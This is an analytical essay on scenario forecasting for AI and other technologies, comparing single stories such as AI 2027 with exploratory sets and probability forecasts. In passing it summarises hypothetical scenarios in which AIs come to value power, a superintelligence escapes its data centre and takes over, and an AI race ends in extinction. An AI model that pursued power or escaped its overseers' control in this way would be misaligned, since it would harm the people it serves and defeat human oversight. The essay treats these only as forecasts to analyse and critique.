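# Scenario forecasting: planning for transformative technology with explicit stories that may prove wrong

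## What a scenario forecast is and how it can be wrong

A scenario forecast is a dated story about one possible future, in which each event helps cause the next. For example, a company might release a product in one month and a government might react some months later. The story is its writers' best guess, and anyone can later check it against events. American defence analysts wrote similar stories about nuclear war during the Cold War, the oil company Shell adapted the practice around 1970, and a few researchers have more recently applied it to artificial intelligence. People who plan with such a story make decisions now based on events that may come late, in a different order, or never.

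The word "scenario" has no settled meaning. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, describes scholars who admit their confusion about it, and traces the complaint back to a remark by Khakee in 1991. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the US climate science programme, defines a scenario loosely enough to suit nearly everyone, as a description of potential future conditions that helps people decide under uncertainty. Scenario forecasts are a small part of what this definition covers, and many scenario planners would rather exclude them because they think of scenarios as the alternative to forecasting.

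### A story and a number

A probability forecast states the chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) give the example of whether China will have de facto control of Itu Aba, a Taiwan-controlled island in the South China Sea, on 31 December 2020. A forecaster might answer 10%, then raise it to 20% if the news gets worse. The question passes what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test, meaning that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the questioner had in mind. When the date arrives, somebody checks who controls the island and scores the forecast.

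Someone writing a scenario forecast on the same question would have to describe how China takes the island. Perhaps Chinese coastguard ships surround it after a quarrel over fishing, the garrison runs short of supplies, Washington sends a destroyer and then recalls it, and the garrison leaves in November. This invented story gives no odds, but it raises matters that a 10% estimate leaves out, such as how long the garrison could hold and how the recall would affect American alliances. It also makes several claims that could turn out false even if China took the island.

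Scoblic and Tetlock argue that the probability of an event is a poor guide to its importance. A forecaster could estimate the probability that Vladimir Putin will give up power within two years without knowing what his departure would mean for relations with the United States. Scoblic and Tetlock still see value in numerical forecasts. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency set up, Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30% better than career CIA analysts who had classified information. But at three to five years out, even the best forecasters' accuracy falls towards that of random guessing. People planning for a new technology often have to look at least that far ahead.

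### Best guesses, explorations and recommendations

People write scenarios for at least three purposes, and a reader who mistakes one for another will judge the scenario by the wrong standard.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a best guess at what would happen. They state that their goal is predictive accuracy and that they are recommending nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had both worked on AI policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who made the text readable. They drafted the story one period at a time and published it on 3 April 2025. In it, AI agents are clumsy in mid-2025 and gradually improve, while a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world. Alexander summarises the rest in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing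 AI 2027*. Coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research itself. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by early 2028. China steals the weights of the leading American system (the numbers that make up the trained model), and both countries cut corners on safety as they race. The story has two endings, "race" and the more hopeful "slowdown", which split at a branch point, a moment when a decision or event could change what follows. The year in the title was the one they thought most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later.

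Exploratory scenarios describe several plausible futures, usually without giving them probabilities, so that people can prepare for more than one. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five. They differ in how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control the most advanced systems, and each has two endings. In "The Plateau", developers run short of good training data and investment. In one ending, cheap, modest AI spreads widely and does people some good. In the other, a last enormous training run succeeds, a rival openly releases a comparable model, outsiders strip its safeguards in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

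Özcan and colleagues say that they are not predicting a single outcome. In this tradition, calling a scenario "plausible" is a weak claim. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses the word to mean that a scenario can happen, not that it is likely, and treats every scenario in a set as equally plausible. Events can therefore hardly refute an exploratory set unless something happens that none of its scenarios came close to describing. A better criticism of such a set is that it did not help anyone prepare.

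A recommended scenario describes what its writers think should happen, to show that a plan could work. According to Timewell, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published one called *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments take decisive action and hold back superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the story "a recommendation, not a prediction", but says it is plausible enough to aim for. The Hudson Institute's older *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes a similar "normative" approach, in which the analyst first picks a future to reach or avoid, even an improbable one like world government, and then asks what events might lead there.

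*AI 2040* describes a deal between Washington and Beijing but does not predict one, so the absence of a deal would not by itself make it a bad forecast. It does forecast that, without government action, superintelligence would have come in 2030. The case for the plan relies on that claim, so a reader can fairly ask for the evidence.

### Kahn, Wack and the oil shock

Herman Kahn was a mathematician and physicist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the US Air Force had set up. His colleagues wanted to use calculation to devise a nuclear strategy, but the early results were poor. Scoblic and Tetlock recount that RAND's first attempt called for a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers that would carry no bombs, because there was too little fissile material to arm them. The planes were meant to overwhelm Soviet air defences, regardless of what happened to the pilots.

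Planners lacked a history from which to draw analogies, so Kahn invented artificial case histories, which he called "ersatz experience". *The Future of Scenarios* (Galison, 2014) quotes one in which Nikita Khrushchev worries about ordering a surprise attack. He imagines telephoning the launch officer to say "Fire!" and the officer pretending that the line is bad. The scene is a joke, but it raises the possibility that a frightened officer might not carry out the order, which a table of expected damage would leave out. According to Galison, one advantage Kahn saw in scenarios was that they force analysts to deal with details and with how people and institutions interact.

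Prospect recounts that critics accused Kahn of thinking about the unknowable. But according to Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Kahn insisted that his scenarios were hypothetical and saw no use for probabilities in them. He valued plausibility but also distrusted it, and warned in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* that history is likely to produce sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible.

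Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work and wanted to try it on oil. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes the attempt. His team first combined two obvious uncertainties, how much natural gas France would have and whether it would liberalise its oil market. The four neat scenarios this produced didn't help anyone make decisions. A second set of four, for Shell's top management, was no more useful. The planners then considered the interests of each oil-producing country. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink in the later 1970s, which gave it a reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend and would do better to leave oil in the ground. No country had both the reserves to meet the growth in demand that everyone expected and a motive to pump them.

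Wack called this kind of finding a predetermined element, meaning something that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences haven't arrived yet. He compared it to monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who sees the rain can tell that the river will rise at towns downstream some days later.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, an oil supply disruption came in 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate a price agreement. The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil, to show optimistic managers how much had to go right. One B scenario required what Wack called three miracles: huge discoveries in every oil province at once, producers content to drain their reserves for their customers, and no crisis that required spare capacity. By 1973 the planners had dropped the B family and made the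 disruption their baseline.

The embargo came that autumn. By Wack's account, his team had expected prices to rise fast and producers to hold back output for political reasons. They did not know how soon this would happen, how high prices would go or how the various players would react, and the date in the 1972 scenarios was about two years too late. The scenarios also left out the trigger. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that they dealt with producer revenues and oil supply, whereas the embargo followed the Egyptian-Israeli war of October 1973. In the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios.

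Most of this account comes from Wack himself, who wrote it twelve years later and had a method to defend. Harvard Business Review (2013) is more guarded. It credits Wack and his colleagues with envisioning the decade's crises "to some extent", and adds that Shell's kind of scenario planning has never really been about predicting the future. That remark fits awkwardly with 1973, because Wack's team forecast the disruption itself without qualification, even though he argued that companies should stop looking for better forecasts. The team explored only what they could not settle, mainly the disruption's timing, its size and the response to it.

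### Five ways to be wrong

If a scenario makes fifty claims, some of them will be wrong. How much an error harms a plan depends on whether the false claim was a load-bearing assumption, meaning one whose failure would change the conclusions, or a detail the writer added for concreteness. Because plans rely on different claims, an error that does no harm to one plan can ruin another.

Dates are the easiest to check. *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forerunner to *AI 2027*, has the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024. Astral Codex Ten notes that the restrictions arrived in late 2022. This error would have mattered little to an American official who had used the story to think about life under export controls, but a Chinese company that had planned to stockpile chips during 2023 would have been too late. Shell's planners tried to estimate the effect of this kind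 of error in advance. To measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early, they wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came later than expected. One delayed it by five years, roughly the time it took to bring a new oil facility into service, and the other by fifteen, roughly the time it took to pay the facility off.

A scenario can also get the order of events wrong. Wack's team did not know when the oil shock would hit, so they simulated it before, during and after a cyclical downturn. As a result, they prepared for a much worse slump than they would otherwise have expected. In *AI 2027*, the American government forms closer ties with the AI companies in early 2027, and China steals the weights at around the same time. If the theft came a year earlier, a plan that relied on federal agencies to secure the data centres would fail, but a company that had tightened its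 own security at the start would be no worse off.

A scenario's mechanism is wrong when the outcome arrives by another route, or when the expected cause occurs without the outcome. War set off the 1973 embargo. This made little difference to a Shell manager deciding whether to build another refinery, because higher oil prices and slower growth in demand were reasons not to build whatever the trigger. It mattered more to a negotiator who had spent two years preparing for talks expected in 1975. The 2021 story was wrong in the second way. Language models improved greatly, but the rise in AI-generated propaganda that Kokotajlo expected from them did not happen, so a plan to counter it would have been of little use. *AI 2027* depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research. If similar abilities came from larger data centres alone, inspectors looking for automated research inside the companies would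 miss them, but inspectors counting chips might not.

Some errors in a scenario affect only incidental details. Galison describes a group of futurists whom the US Department of Energy asked to imagine how people might break into a nuclear waste store in New Mexico at any time in the next 10,000 years. In their story for 2091, a "Feminist Alternative Potash Corporation" reads the warning markers, disbelieves them and digs. The marker's designer can ignore the absurd company, but has to plan for people who may understand a warning and still not believe it. OpenBrain, the fictional company in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, is a similarly incidental detail. Its lead over its rivals, which they imagine as three to nine months, may seem incidental too. But the length matters if someone proposes that OpenBrain pause and use its lead to work on safety, because nine months might be enough for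 useful work and three might not.

A scenario can get the events right and still lead to the wrong policy conclusion. This is the most harmful of the five errors, and checking the scenario's dates will not reveal it. One reader may take the theft of the weights in *AI 2027* as an argument for a treaty with China, while another takes it as an argument for more secrecy and a faster race, and the events alone cannot settle which of them is right. *AI 2040* states its conclusion explicitly, and a reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement challenged it. He objected that the story assumes political leaders will have come to see AI as the safety community does by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that Washington might take over the companies. If he is right about the politics, the plan would fail even if superintelligence is as close as the group believes.

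### Mitigation and adaptation

Planners can respond to a bad scenario with mitigation, which makes a harmful development less likely or less severe, or with adaptation, which prepares society to cope if it comes. The delay to superintelligence in *AI 2040* is mitigation. Most of the resilience that the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* calls for in cybersecurity, economic structures and information ecosystems is adaptation. Shell's planners warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, which could have mitigated the oil shock by curbing consumption early, but concluded that those governments would react only after the fact. Shell itself could not stop the shock, so it adapted by passing more decisions down to its national companies, because it expected each country to be hit differently.

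The five errors affect these responses to different degrees. Mitigation usually has to be in place before the event and act on its cause, so a wrong date or mechanism can make it worthless. Adaptation deals with consequences, so Shell's looser structure would have been useful whatever caused the price rise. But adaptation still has a downside if the event comes late. A company that stopped building refineries fifteen years too soon would have lost fifteen years of growth to its competitors.

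## Whether to commit to one story

Shell's planners presented six scenarios in 1972 and narrowed them down a year later. Kokotajlo and his co-authors told a single story that split only towards the end. Anyone planning for a new technology has to choose between these approaches or ask for probabilities instead of stories. People can commit to a story without believing it will happen.

Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, interviewed Eli Lifland about how the *AI 2027* group wrote its scenario. On large questions, such as whether AI systems would turn out misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and how far governments would get involved, the group tried to depict what it thought most likely. It then filled in details that it knew were unlikely. For example, the group had to give the AIs in the story particular goals, so it had them come to value power, and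 other things useful for almost any purpose, for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### What the writer gains

In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo argued to the journalist Jasmine Sun that writing about the future year by year raises questions that people miss when they think about it in general terms. While writing *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, he reached a point where large numbers of people were talking to chatbots, and he had to work out what would happen next. People would ask the chatbots about their feelings and opinions, so the companies would need to decide how the chatbots replied. They might train them to repeat an approved line or to be dull, but users would dislike dull chatbots and demand more personality. Kokotajlo says he would not have thought about any of this without going through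 the years in order.

Another example comes from an unpublished scenario that he wrote while working at OpenAI. One company pulls ahead because its AI has begun to speed up its own research. Its rivals, a few months behind, now have a reason to raise the alarm about safety and call for regulation. The writer of such a story has to decide whether the leader and each of its rivals want regulation, whereas a person asked about AI companies in the abstract would probably give one answer for the whole industry.

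When Kokotajlo and his colleagues reached the strangest part of 2027, they stopped writing and ran several war games, a kind of tabletop exercise. In his favourite example, players used their very capable AIs to develop a lie detector that worked on people. This changed the treaty talks between the United States and China, because each side could now question the other's leaders every day about whether anyone under them was cheating. The American president also tested his own officials and found that some had been feigning loyalty, and the game ended with a coup and a countercoup.

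These examples are not evidence that the events will happen. A reliable lie detector may never exist, however capable AI becomes. The examples also don't all favour writing a single story. The idea for the lie detector came out of a game, and the group decided against turning any of its games into the scenario. A planner who wrote five exploratory scenarios in the same detail might have thought of it too. But that planner could let a treaty hold in one scenario and collapse in another without deciding which was more likely. Someone writing a single story has to choose one outcome, have a reason for choosing it, and start the next period from there.

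### What readers gain

Some people who would never open a technical forecast will read a story. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, about a million people visited *AI 2027* in its first few weeks. Sun doubts many of its predictions but is glad it exists because it got people to consider a wider range of outcomes than they usually do. Experiments would be needed to test whether readers judged the future any better afterwards, since the size of the readership doesn't show this.

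Readers can also hold the writers to account. Kokotajlo complains that few of the people who understand AI best write down what they expect, and that the rest can't be criticised later for what they thought. If more of them wrote scenarios, he argues, outsiders could tell who had understood the technology and who had only seemed to. Some of his own credibility comes from his 2021 story, much of which proved correct. He expects plenty of criticism in 2027 for whatever his newer story got wrong.

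Two people who disagree can use the same idea on a smaller scale. Each spends a few hours writing a dated scenario, and then they look for where the two diverge. The scenarios might match for the first three years, after which one has AI rapidly improving itself and the other has it gradually changing the economy. The comparison shows them what they agree on and roughly when events will start to favour one scenario over the other. *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work, but Kokotajlo has run sessions in which people wrote their scenarios in three hours.

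### The case for several scenarios

Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, starts from the poor record of AI forecasting. In a large survey of AI experts, respondents disagreed so widely that many had to be wrong, and their answers changed with the wording of the questions. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, by one analysis. In a later tournament on existential risk, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record) and specialists argued for months without converging on the danger from AI. If none of these people can tell which future is coming, a planner has little basis for picking one.

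The group therefore recommends testing each strategy in several futures. The planner first chooses some "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine which policies would work. One might be whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, arrives in about five years, in about twenty, or not within any period that matters for the plan. Another might be whether making AGI safe is easy, hard or something in between. Combining the three values of each parameter gives nine scenarios.

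Considering when AGI arrives together with how hard it is to make safe can change a planner's mind. AGI in twenty years looks better than AGI in five when timing is considered alone, but if safety is easy, AI might do so much good that five years would be better. A planner who works only with *AI 2027*, in which AGI comes soon and is hard to control, isn't prompted to consider this possibility.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield, whose parameters could combine in 486 ways. Hua and Belfield assessed the parameters one at a time instead, which lost most of the benefit of combining them. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million possible scenarios. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer method to reduce the total to four. Convergence Analysis acknowledges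 that those four scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' forecasts, so a planner who turned to scenarios because experts could not forecast AI would still be relying on expert forecasts.

Convergence Analysis also concedes that few strategies will work in every scenario. If one strategy works only when AGI is far off and another only when it is close, somebody still has to decide which timeline is more likely.

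### The case for probabilities

The best argument for separate probability forecasts is that people can learn to make them better. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) reports that when researchers scored thousands of answers to questions about world events, they found that about an hour of training improved accuracy by around 10%. Picking the best forecasters, putting them in teams and combining their estimates also helped. The best forecasters predicted events about 400 days away as accurately as ordinary participants predicted events 80 days away. Scenario writers get far less feedback, because they publish few scenarios and wait years to find out how accurate each one was.

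Tetlock also worries about "story lock-in". He recalls an experiment in which people tried to recognise a picture as it slowly became clearer. Those who watched from the beginning did worse than those who joined halfway, because they had already formed wrong ideas about it. Similarly, a former deputy director of the CIA said that the analysts quickest to see that East Germany was falling apart were the ones who had just been assigned to it. Someone who has spent half a year on a story about AI, and has defended it in public, may be slow to see that it is wrong.

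But a question that somebody can score has to be narrow, and the decisions that matter are usually broad. Tetlock suggests asking several narrow questions that together bear on the broad one. Even so, a question can measure the wrong thing. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who researches the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, criticises a Metaculus question about "human-machine parity" by 2040. To reach parity, an AI must answer exam questions in physics, mathematics and computer science at least as well as three graduate students. Huang asks whether an AI that did so would be very capable or only well suited to those subjects. A planner given a probability of 80% still wouldn't know which. Her co-host Jessica Dai, who is critical of *AI 2027*, grants that it at least describes a pathway.

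### Scoblic and Tetlock's combination

Scoblic and Tetlock proposed in 2020 that planners combine scenarios with probability forecasts, because each supplies what the other lacks. Axios' *A new science of prediction* illustrates this with the COVID-19 pandemic, then in its first year. In one scenario, governments soon control the virus and life returns to normal. In another, it persists for months or years and globalisation unravels. No president could prepare fully for both, so planners look for an early event that would help show which is unfolding, such as the distribution of an effective vaccine by the following spring, and ask forecasters how likely it is. If forecasters think it unlikely, the government prepares for a long pandemic.

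Under this arrangement, forecasters answer questions about the next few months, which they do well, instead of trying to see five years ahead. The scenarios show why their answers matter. Tetlock suggested something similar in 2015 and warned that planners would need to update their indicators every year.

The hard part is choosing the signposts. Axios notes that journalists wrote nothing about the original 2012 paper on the gene-editing technique CRISPR because they didn't see its importance. Eight years later, its discoverers won a Nobel Prize. Good forecasters could have estimated how fast gene editing would spread, but only if somebody had thought to ask them.

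A single story also contains signposts, since every dated event in it is one. But if an event in *AI 2027* fails to happen, a planner who has only that story learns that it has gone wrong somewhere, but not what to expect instead. With several scenarios, the planner may find that the event's absence fits one of the others.

### False certainty

Sun asked Kokotajlo whether telling the future as a definite series of events makes a very improbable sequence sound certain. Kokotajlo agreed that it can. He said the scenario is one path through a branching tree of possible futures, and the chance of it happening exactly as written is extremely small. He still expects broad similarities between the story and what happens.

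Huang is not satisfied with this kind of answer. She says that presenting a precise line backed by research and then adding that the margins of error are very wide sends a mixed message, because by then readers have fixed on the line. The fictional 2028 election in *AI 2027* shows how this can happen. Vice President Vance wins it, but Kokotajlo told Sun that the group was not confident Vance would even run. They asked people in Washington, found nobody knew, and went with their best guess. Someone who reads only the story cannot tell that this claim has much less support than the claims about computing power, on which the group published detailed forecasts.

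The format can also let its writers excuse failed predictions too easily. Dai suspects that if an event due in November 2025 failed to happen, they would reply that the general trend still held. Lifland's distinction between main claims and incidental details is reasonable, but it makes this defence easy if the writers wait to see what happens before deciding which claims are which. Readers could hold them to account more easily if the writers marked their main claims in advance, gave each a probability and named the events that would make them abandon it.

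Dates in a title make the problem worse. Scott Alexander subtitled his introduction to *AI 2027* at Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but people remember the title. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* predicts a backlash if 2027 passes quietly, even though nobody associated with the scenario was more than 95% sure of transformative AI within twenty years. Its author wishes the group behind the scenario had predicted the backlash more prominently, instead of in places such as a footnote. A LessWrong user whom Sun cites also complains that errors in the group's model helped create a dangerous illusion of certainty.

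Kokotajlo's preferred remedy is for more people to write more scenarios, until readers can see the branching possibilities for themselves. This has been slow to happen. His group held a contest and received about fifteen entries, most of them poor. In one, life went on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre and took over.

### Doom made to look inevitable

Huang mainly objects to the story's effect on readers. She wants people to see the future as something they construct, but *AI 2027* seemed to her to present it as something nobody could stop. She asks why the authors, if they hoped the story would not come true, did not draw attention to the points where people could change the outcome. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the story depressing.

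One discouraged friend is weak evidence about a million readers, some of whom may have been moved to act. Huang and Dai's criticisms of the plot are stronger. *AI 2027* has one marked branch point, at which an oversight committee votes on whether to slow down. Huang finds it odd that a six-to-four vote leads to human extinction if it goes one way and to people settling the solar system if it goes the other. Dai sees other decision points in the story that were left unexplored. Huang adds that even the hopeful "slowdown" ending involves very little of the coordination that is central to climate policy. She would have preferred something readers could explore, with each outcome tied to the actions that lead to it.

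Kokotajlo had already replied to Huang on social media, and she reports his answer fairly. He said the group would publish a positive vision and recommendations later, which would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. He also thought a broad public conversation was better than relying on a few powerful people. Huang wondered why the group had not waited and published everything together. The recommendations came fifteen months later, in *AI 2040*. By then many readers had presumably seen the warning and moved on, so her point about timing was a good one. The group could have marked the main decision points in the original with little extra work and without recommending anything.

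### Advocacy presented as forecasting

Another critic in Sun's introduction argues that forecasts, like expert surveys, mix evidence with advocacy because the people who frame them have their own aims. Some friendly readers have also taken *AI 2027* as advocacy. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus doubts the story but mostly approves of what he takes to be its purpose, which is to stir up fear about AI.

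Kokotajlo denies that this was the intention. He says most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess correctly. He admits that the story is entertaining after Alexander's rewriting, and that it leads people to conclude that everyone may die. Sun finds him believable because he put dates on his claims and will look foolish if they are wrong.

Giving dates shows that the authors were willing to be wrong in public, but it doesn't rule out a more ordinary kind of bias. Huang observes that the forces driving the story are the ones AI safety researchers already worried about. People who have spent years on one danger find it easier to imagine in detail, and that can influence what they choose to put in a scenario. Outside reviewers can correct some of this bias, and more than a hundred people commented on a draft, but the authors chose whom to ask.

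A better check would be an equally detailed story by someone who disagrees. Kokotajlo says he would love to see one from the optimists at AI companies, explaining how they will make AI safe and who will control it. He was disappointed by a blog post from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which gave dates but skipped both questions. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had no dates and assumed that the AIs were safe. So far, the only optimistic account as detailed as Kokotajlo's is the "slowdown" ending, which he helped write.

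### What publication does to events

A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about what it describes, and a self-defeating one helps prevent it. Neither can happen unless people who hear the forecast can affect the outcome. Dai's example is public betting on who would become pope, which made no difference because the bettors had no vote. In an election they do, and some people believe that Hillary Clinton lost in 2016 partly because forecasts showed her so far ahead that supporters stayed home. Dai calls this an after-the-fact explanation and doubts that anybody would admit to staying home for that reason.

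*AI 2027* could become self-fulfilling in more than one way. Kokotajlo worries that AI companies will use it to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety, by arguing that China or a less careful rival would otherwise win. Dai describes a related danger in national security, where officials who expect a rival to escalate will interpret whatever it does as escalation, respond in kind and so provoke the escalation they feared. A vivid story in which China steals an American AI could encourage officials to interpret China's actions this way.

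Kokotajlo says the objection keeps him up at night a bit, but he replies that the companies would have found some other excuse and that the public needs to know where things are heading. He compares staying silent to riding a bus toward a cliff when nobody may mention the cliff in case the driver accelerates. The analogy supports warning the public, but it does not settle how. A warning that also explained how to slow down might do more good.

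He has less patience with the idea that future AIs will read stories about AI takeovers in their training data and act them out. He says that if an AI's good behaviour depends on never having read such a story, the AI is unsafe whether or not it has read one. He compares this to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket. Engineers should take them out, but the astronauts still should not board. This is a good reason to blame the builders, but the stories could still have an effect.

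The influence of *AI 2027* in Washington is hard to establish. It certainly had readers there, since the group consulted think-tank and congressional staff about its drafts. But those readers might have put some of their own views into the story, so their later agreement with it wouldn't show that it had persuaded them. To show an effect, one would have to identify a decision that officials made differently because they had read the story. Neither Kokotajlo nor his critics identify one in these conversations, although Huang thinks Kokotajlo underrates his influence.

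### The Citrini sell-off

A clearer case is "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published with co-author Alap Shah on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, looking back on how AI replaced office workers on a huge scale. In the memo, as Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen by 38%.

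The next day, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by more than 800 points, and only 27% of stocks rose. That afternoon, DePorre (2026) called Citrini's memo the primary reason. Oninvest reports that all the stocks the memo named fell by several percent. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners mistook for news.

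Other explanations fit the same facts. DePorre himself describes a market already nervous after AI had hit one industry after another. Earlier that month, in an essay that Fortune (2026) says drew 85 million views, the AI executive Matt Shumer had warned office workers to be afraid. Greenberg, an investment writer, had long thought that any headline might bring share prices down, and he took the fall as a sign of how fragile they were. The losses of the named companies are weaker evidence of the memo's effect than they seem, because Citrini would naturally have named businesses that investors already thought vulnerable to AI. Comparing them with equally vulnerable companies that the memo left out would give better evidence.

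Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction, which is about right. The timing and the traders' own accounts make some effect likely, but they don't show how large it was. The forecast did not fulfil itself, because the crash in the memo follows from mass unemployment and collapsing consumer spending, whereas the real fall followed from investors' fears about such things. The memo certainly started an argument, since the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days.

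Citrini had not committed to its story, calling the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" in a post quoted by TheStreet Pro. TheStreet Pro's writer added that investors had long discussed the same fears and that the specific timeline was new. If the memo moved the market, dates and vivid detail were enough to do so without any claim that the events were likely. A planner who publishes an exploratory scenario to avoid the risks of forecasting may still run some of them.

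### Conditions that favour each choice

A single story is most useful when the planner does not yet know what to ask. This is common with a new technology, where much depends on how companies and governments react to one another. The writers need to know the field well enough to have a real best guess, and they should be able to consult someone who expects a different future. The finished story can justify investigating lie detectors or asking what trailing companies would want, but it is weak grounds for spending money that the planner cannot get back if the story's date is wrong.

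When a decision is hard to reverse, planning with several scenarios is safer than committing to one. A government designing an AI treaty that must last twenty years should know how the treaty would work if AGI came in five years and if it never came. A planner can combine at most about two or three parameters by hand and still examine every result. If the best action differs between scenarios, the planner will also need probabilities.

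Probabilities alone are enough when the event is near and well defined and the planner already knows what to do whether or not it happens. For example, a hospital deciding whether to order extra beds for the winter needs the odds of a bad flu season more than a story about one.

Scoblic and Tetlock's combination suits an organisation that can change course and will keep paying people to watch the signposts, because the scenarios soon go out of date if nobody is watching.

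Publication is a separate decision. A company that writes a scenario for its own use can learn from it without alarming anyone, but it gets no outside criticism, and nobody can later hold it to its forecast. Writers who publish should think about who will read the story and what those readers could do. If some of them can change the outcome, the story should include the points where they could act.

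## Writing the scenario, period by period

Kokotajlo worked out a procedure for writing a single story in 2021, and he and his colleagues expanded it for *AI 2027*. The writers choose a question and an end point, collect trends, and describe the first few months. Then they ask what each government and company would do next, and repeat this until they reach an ending. Afterwards they add branches, send the draft to critics and rewrite it. Workshop participants have done a short version in 75 minutes. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that his 2021 story took about two months of half-time work.

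### The question and the end point

The 2021 story seems to have begun at an online workshop held by AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts the future of AI. Kokotajlo recalls that participants understood the task very differently. He and some others wrote dated timelines starting from the present, while many wrote fiction about a character, such as a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband. Such a story can be good, but nobody can check it against events or compare it with a timeline.

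A later workshop template, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, leaves less room for this. Writers have to give their real best guess of how someone creates AGI in a year they choose and what happens afterwards. The suggested definition of AGI is strict: an AI as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, and faster and cheaper than human labour. Without a shared definition, two people could expect the same events and still disagree by ten years about when AGI arrives.

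The writers also have to decide where to stop. A planner should continue at least until the decision in question has had its main effects. Kokotajlo planned in 2021 to continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or something equally final, but he published when he got to 2026 so that readers' comments could help him with the later years. *Scenario forecasting workshop* divided the time between the present and superintelligence into five stages rather than years. Stages make it easier to compare writers who disagree about dates, but calendar years are easier to check.

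### Collecting trends

Kokotajlo's group published five research supplements with *AI 2027*. SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, lists them as forecasts of compute, timelines (when AI will reach a given level of ability), takeoff (how fast it will improve after that), AI goals and security. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue.

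These forecasts set limits on the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵ operations, and they give their fictional Agent-1 4×10²⁷, 200 times as many. Someone in the story then has to build the data centres, find the electricity and pay for both.

Forecasting more trends does not always help. Romeo Dean and a colleague ran a version of the workshop for a student group and asked members to forecast seven AI benchmarks. The organisers later thought three would have been enough, unless members had much more time.

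### One trend at two speeds

A single trend can produce very different stories depending on its speed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AIs. It gives an AI tasks, mostly in software, for which it has measured or estimated how long a skilled person needs. AIs usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how much human work the AI can replace. METR (2026) warns that it doesn't measure how long the AI can work on its own, and the AI usually finishes much faster than the person would.

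Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Someone writing a scenario that month could have rounded this to one hour and multiplied it by 2^(m/d), where m is the number of months elapsed and d is the number of months per doubling. After a year, the horizon would be about 3.3 hours (2^(12/7)) if it doubled every seven months, or 8 hours (2³) if it doubled every four.

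| Doubling time | February 2026 | February 2027 | Reaches 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | August 2028 |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | February 2027 |

At the slower rate, the chapter for 2026 begins with AIs that can do about half of the tasks that take an engineer a morning. Engineers give them small jobs and check the results. The AI companies sell them as time-saving tools, and their own researchers still plan and run most experiments. A government in this chapter has reason to think about jobs and copyright, but little reason to post guards at data centres.

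At the faster rate, the same chapter begins with tasks that take a full working day and ends with tasks that take eight days. By then, a company could give an AI a research experiment that would take a person more than a week, run many copies, and keep whichever results held up. It might keep its best model for its own research instead of selling it. Its rivals and foreign intelligence agencies would want to know what it had. The slower story doesn't reach this point until August 2028, eighteen months later. A planner who used the slower story might put off tightening security until after a theft had happened.

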